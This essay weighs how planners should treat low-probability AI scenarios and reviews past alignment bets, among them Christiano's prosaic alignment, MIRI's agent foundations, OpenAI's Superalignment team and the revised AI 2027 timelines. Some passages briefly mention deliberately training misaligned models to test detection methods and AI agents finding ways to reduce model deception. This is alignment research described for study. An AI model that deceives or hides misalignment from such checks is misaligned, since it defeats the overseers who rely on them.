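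In both voting and emergency planning, small individual chances add up when people act together. One voter almost never matters, but all the voters together certainly decide the election. The 10,000 emergency planners together have a 1% chance of preventing a disaster, and each planner's chance is small mainly because so many people share the work. But if 10,000 people gave their wallets to Pascal's mugger, the chance of a reward would hardly rise, because every payment depends on the same absurd claim, which is almost certainly a lie.

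### Which AI plans are Pascalian?

Forecasters now consider early arrival too likely for it to count as a Pascalian scenario. Even Ord's broad forecast gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. In their November 2026 update, which moved their earlier dates forward, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Preparing for a 20% risk is ordinary prudence, and a planner can do it while consistently rejecting fanaticism.

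A particular plan for that scenario may still be Pascalian. The table compares the emergency planner with members of two schemes that depend on chains of assumptions. Each scheme needs 1,000 people and would certainly prevent everyone's death if all its assumptions held. The last column counts only people alive today.

| Plan | Chance that the plan prevents disaster | Chance that one member makes the difference | Lives one member saves in expectation |
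|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Five assumptions, each 30% likely | about 1 in 400 | about 1 in 400,000 | about 20,000 |
| Ten assumptions, each 10% likely | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 |

The scheme with five assumptions will probably fail, but it is a reasonable long shot if its estimates are right. The stronger objection, from Yudkowsky, is that people who build such schemes usually overestimate the probability of every assumption. The people working on the scheme with ten assumptions can justify their work only by counting trillions of future lives, and at such low odds they have little reason to think they are more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one.

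A planner can test for this by counting only present lives, or by capping the value of the future. If the plan still compares well with other uses of the money, the case for it doesn't depend only on the size of the stakes. Emergency planning passes easily on these figures. The ten-assumption scheme fails, and so does the mugger's offer if Pascal caps the reward at what he might realistically live to enjoy.

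Halving the probabilities shows how much a plan depends on optimism. If the planner halves the chance of early AI, the chance that the programme works, and each member's share of the effect, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 1,000, which is still far more than 27. Halving the probability of each assumption in the ten-assumption scheme makes it about a thousand times less likely to work. But the mugger's offer passes this test. At half of Pascal's original probability, it is still worth 49 happy days after subtracting the value of the wallet, because the mugger set the reward so high.

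The mugger's offer fails a more basic test because no evidence supports the probability. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. A lottery ticket has a known chance of winning, so someone who puts it at one in ten million won't be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion only to express his disbelief, and he could as easily have named a number a million times smaller.

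The emergency planner's numbers fall between these extremes. Measurements and scored forecasts support the credence in early AI, but there is much less evidence for the 5% chance that the programme works. That figure would have to be nearly 300 times too high for malaria nets to be the better use of $100,000, assuming the work is no more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one. A planner who isn't confident in that assumption should look for evidence about the plan's effects before counting more future lives in the stakes.

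## How have past bets on one scenario turned out?

Several researchers and organisations have written down which future they were preparing for, and enough time has passed to see how their work turned out. To judge such a bet, a reader needs to know which scenario the planners assumed, how likely they thought it was, what they spent, whether the scenario happened and, if not, how much of the work was still useful. The planners' original probability is often missing, and without it nobody can tell a reasonable long shot from an overconfident prediction.

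Suppose a team can either do 2 units of good for certain or take on a project that would do 15 units in a scenario with a 20% probability and nothing otherwise. The project's expected value is 3 units, so the team should choose it, even though it has an 80% chance of achieving nothing. If the project would do only 5 units of good in that scenario, its expected value would be 1 unit, and choosing it would be a mistake even if the scenario then happened. But if this weaker project also did 1.5 units of good when the scenario didn't happen, its expected value would be 2.2 units, and it would be the better choice.

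A handful of cases can't show whether planners' probabilities are accurate. Planners who give 20% to scenarios that happen 10% of the time have a 59% chance of losing five bets out of five, but planners whose 20% is accurate still have a 33% chance of losing all five. Telling the two groups apart by the usual statistical standards would take about 100 independent bets. There are far fewer bets below, and they are known partly because the people who made them are prominent. They also aren't independent, since most depended on how far and how fast existing machine-learning methods would go.

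### Christiano's bet on familiar methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the largest focus of alignment research should probably be "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%. He added that someone in 1990 who had to describe how human-level AI might work could easily have given the same group of possibilities a 10 to 20% chance. Much of his argument was therefore about leverage, and he didn't claim that prosaic AI was the most likely scenario.

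He thought researchers could start at once, because existing alignment proposals depended little on details that were still unknown. Access to the finished AI might make researchers several times more efficient, but it wouldn't give them a solution if they had no idea how to proceed. Even if the details turned out to be critical, researchers could bet on the most likely version of them. If that version had a 25% chance of being right, knowing the details in advance would make their work at most four times as effective.

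Christiano also expected the work to carry over to other kinds of advanced AI, which would probably use many of the same techniques. Failure could be useful too, because strong evidence that nobody could align prosaic AI would show that people had to rely on coordination instead, and might persuade AI developers to take it seriously.

His last argument was about when AI would arrive. He guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because returns diminish as more people work on a problem. He also thought early AI was much more likely to be prosaic than late AI. If there were a 30% chance of AI within 15 years, and a 25% chance that early AI would be prosaic but only a 5% chance that late AI would be, the overall probability of prosaic AI would be 11%. Counting early work ten times as much would raise prosaic AI's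 decision weight to 21%. On these figures, the timing argument roughly doubles the weight, but most of the case for focusing heavily on prosaic AI has to come from tractability and carry-over.

The scenario is coming true. Today's leading models are neural networks trained with far more data and computing power than those of 2016, and according to the November forecasts, such systems will automate AI research well within Christiano's 15 years. The transformer, the design behind large language models, was invented after he wrote, but it is a better way to build a neural network and hardly a new theory of intelligence.

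The research has been useful, though it hasn't solved the problem. Companies now rely on techniques developed for prosaic systems, including training on human feedback, which Christiano helped create. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if he had to trust what either Claude 3 Opus or a median human would want after ideal reflection, the choice would be a close call. However, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

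The arrival of prosaic AI shows why Christiano's bet was a good one given what he knew, but not that he forecast it well, since his "more than 10%" was only a lower bound. Even if he had been wrong about the scenario, he could still have produced useful work.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Researchers at MIRI disagreed with Christiano about which kind of AI to work on. They tended to favour "principled" AI, built on theories similar to probability theory, over "messy" AI found by training. Some thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, in which case humanity would be in deep trouble unless it understood intelligence much better before building advanced AI. Their bet was mainly about tractability, since someone could expect messy AI to arrive first and still think theory offered the best chance of survival.

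MIRI had already changed course several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions.

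MIRI also hedged by studying systems that learn. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight areas of research on how to give such a system the right objective and how to prevent harmful behaviour when the objective was slightly wrong. In 2017 MIRI shifted its main focus to a new set of research directions that involved much more engineering.

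In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares was writing about the newer research directions, though people sometimes take his statement as a verdict on all of MIRI's theory. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave a broader verdict, writing that MIRI hadn't solved alignment and at least knew that it hadn't.

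To judge whether this was a bad bet or a good one that lost, an outsider would need to know what chance of success MIRI's researchers gave it when they began. The scenario was clearly part of the problem, because a theory that needs decades of work has little value if messy AI arrives within a decade. But the research was also very hard, and nobody knows whether another 30 years would have been enough.

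Critics think MIRI should have seen the scenario coming. In the comments on MIRI's (2024) strategy, one reader recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program an AI that would then improve itself. The reader also said Yudkowsky had mocked neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. Another reader complained that MIRI rarely predicts anything that people could check before a disaster. A defender replied that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its path, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. Even if that is right, the path matters to someone choosing which kind of AI to study.

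In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research because it had become less hopeful about a technical solution and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It planned a website and a short book for general readers, and asked governments to build an "off-switch" so they could halt development if they later chose to.

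This is close to what Christiano had said people should do if aligning prosaic AI turned out to be infeasible, though nobody has proved that it is. MIRI had spent two decades developing arguments about the danger and had a reputation for stating them bluntly, both of which were useful for the new plan. Its technical skills were harder to transfer. A supporter wondered whether staff recruited for research could do policy work, and one member of MIRI's team thought research was still its comparative advantage in the longer run.

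### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it aimed at superintelligence, a harder target than human-level AI. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI was optimistic but said success wasn't guaranteed, and gave no probability.

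According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the Superalignment team planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. People would train it with help from other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour, and examine its internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that their methods could detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

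OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. One person told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant an equal share every year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth.

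Most of these people said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reports that OpenAI merged the team's work into its wider research.

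The bet therefore never got a proper test. If the team received a quarter of the promised computing power for as long as it existed, it would have used only about 5% of the four-year total. The scenario it prepared for looks more likely now than it did in 2023, and nobody has shown that its technical plan couldn't work. The plan failed at OpenAI mostly because it depended on the company keeping a vague promise while competing to release products. That assumption should have been on the list with the technical ones and had its own probability.

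Some of the work survived. In December 2023 the team published a paper on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In an August article, Fortune (2024) listed the paper's first author, Collin Burns, among the researchers who had left.

In 2026 Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents and measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability each method recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days by improving on earlier methods. Copies of Claude then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. In its technical report, Anthropic used the Superalignment team's method as a baseline.

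This is a small version of what the team had hoped for, but it worked only on small models and a task with a clear score. The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the result on a production model. In a later, more encouraging experiment, AI agents found a way to reduce deception that beat experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Leike, now at Anthropic, still favours the team's plan, and writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

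### Bets on having more time

Ord's decision to write *The Precipice* was a bet that AI would leave readers time to act on it, and the bet succeeded. In the Forethought essay, he says he keeps meeting people who work on the biggest risks and tell him the book inspired them.

Ord then made the opposite bet. After the book came out in 2020, he thought there wasn't time to write another. He now believes he gave this argument too much weight. On his own five-year estimate, a book begun in 2020 would have had an effect by about 2025.

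That outcome alone doesn't prove he was wrong to hold back. If his best alternative was half as valuable as a second book, he should have given up the book only if he thought AI was more than 50% likely to arrive before the book had any effect. Ord hasn't said what probability he assumed at the time. His present estimate for the next five years is 20%, which suggests that he didn't make this comparison when he decided.

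Dafoe's attempt to found the field of AI governance, in about 2016, also needed time to attract and train people before it could do much, so it made sense mainly if AI came late. It got that time, and the field is now one of the most useful things to have if AI comes next year, because governments that worry that AI will come in 2027 have practitioners to consult.

The benefit depends on when the slow work started. A field founded in December 2026 would have about a year to prepare for AI at the end of 2027, while Dafoe's will have had 11 years. The success of AI governance is therefore a reason to have started early, but only a weak reason to start a similar field today, unless the founder expects AI to take longer than the new forecasts suggest. Other people presumably tried to found fields at the same time and failed, and because nobody writes essays about those attempts, this one success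 may make such bets look better than they were.

### A forecast that moved both ways

People who planned around *AI 2027* were betting on a date its authors kept changing. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces their medians for human-level AI back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's answers on a forecasting site implied about 2070. His median fell to about 2050 in early 2020 and to 2030 by that November, though he was then forecasting a slightly different event, the point of no return. The change within 2020 was much larger than any he has made since.

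The table gives median dates for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, or the authors' nearest equivalent. The April 2026 row is approximate because the authors said only that both dates had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
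| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By November 2026 the whole team gave a 35 to 65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028.

AI Futures Project later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians, the dates they gave even odds, were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly. When the medians moved later, some newspapers compared the new medians with the old most likely year. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore seemed to have moved three years, from 2027 to 2030, when his median had moved by about two.

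The dates moved later during 2025 because the authors corrected their model and progress fell behind the scenario's pace. They moved earlier in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported faster progress in AI coding than expected. The update estimated that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from an earlier estimate of 5.5 months. In July, AI Futures Project raised its preliminary estimate of progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace.

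In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. They felt "somewhat more confident" because they had improved their methods and evidence. Although better methods had made the August forecast more reasonable, METR's report on Anthropic led them less than three months later to make their largest revision since the scenario appeared.

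The November forecast could also change. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with their combined test score rising by about 29 points a year instead of 15. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast under the 1.9 estimate, but hardly any faster under the 1.1 estimate.

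Revisions to the forecast over 20 months made it hard to plan around any one version. A student who read the scenario as a prediction in April 2025 and gave up a long degree would have seemed hasty by January 2026 but sensible by November. A student who trusted Kokotajlo's January median and began a three-year degree would have expected nearly two years to use it. Ten months later, Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers before that student finished the degree.

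A planner who used the whole distribution would have changed course much less. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of AI that could outperform top experts before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. If work on that scenario had three times the leverage of work on later ones, its decision weight was 54%. In November the middle of the team's range was 50% for an even earlier deadline, which raises the weight to 75%. The planner should have moved more effort towards early AI, but would already have been putting a good deal into it.

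Dismissing the earliest predicted dates as hype would have worked badly over this period. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever the company heads predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. This result comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress, so the rule may not hold in the next slowdown.

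### What survived a change of scenario

In these cases, people and general methods kept their value better than arrangements with a particular organisation. Leike could take the idea of building an AI to do alignment research to Anthropic, and others could use the Superalignment team's published method, but nobody could take the promised computing power. MIRI's arguments were useful in policy work even after its researchers had lost hope in their technical programme. Dafoe's field now helps with a scenario that would arrive far too soon for a new field to prepare for it.

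The results also had different causes. Christiano bet on a scenario that happened, and his kind of research produced techniques that companies use. MIRI was unlucky or mistaken about the scenario and faced a very hard problem. OpenAI may well have been right about the date, but it didn't supply what its own plan required. Ord and Dafoe got the time they needed, but Ord still had to write a good book, and Dafoe had to build a field that governments wanted to consult.

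These cases aren't strong evidence for a general rule, since a few prominent successes and failures can fit almost any pattern. But they suggest that before funders back another project of this kind, they could usefully ask what its staff could take with them if it closed after ten months.
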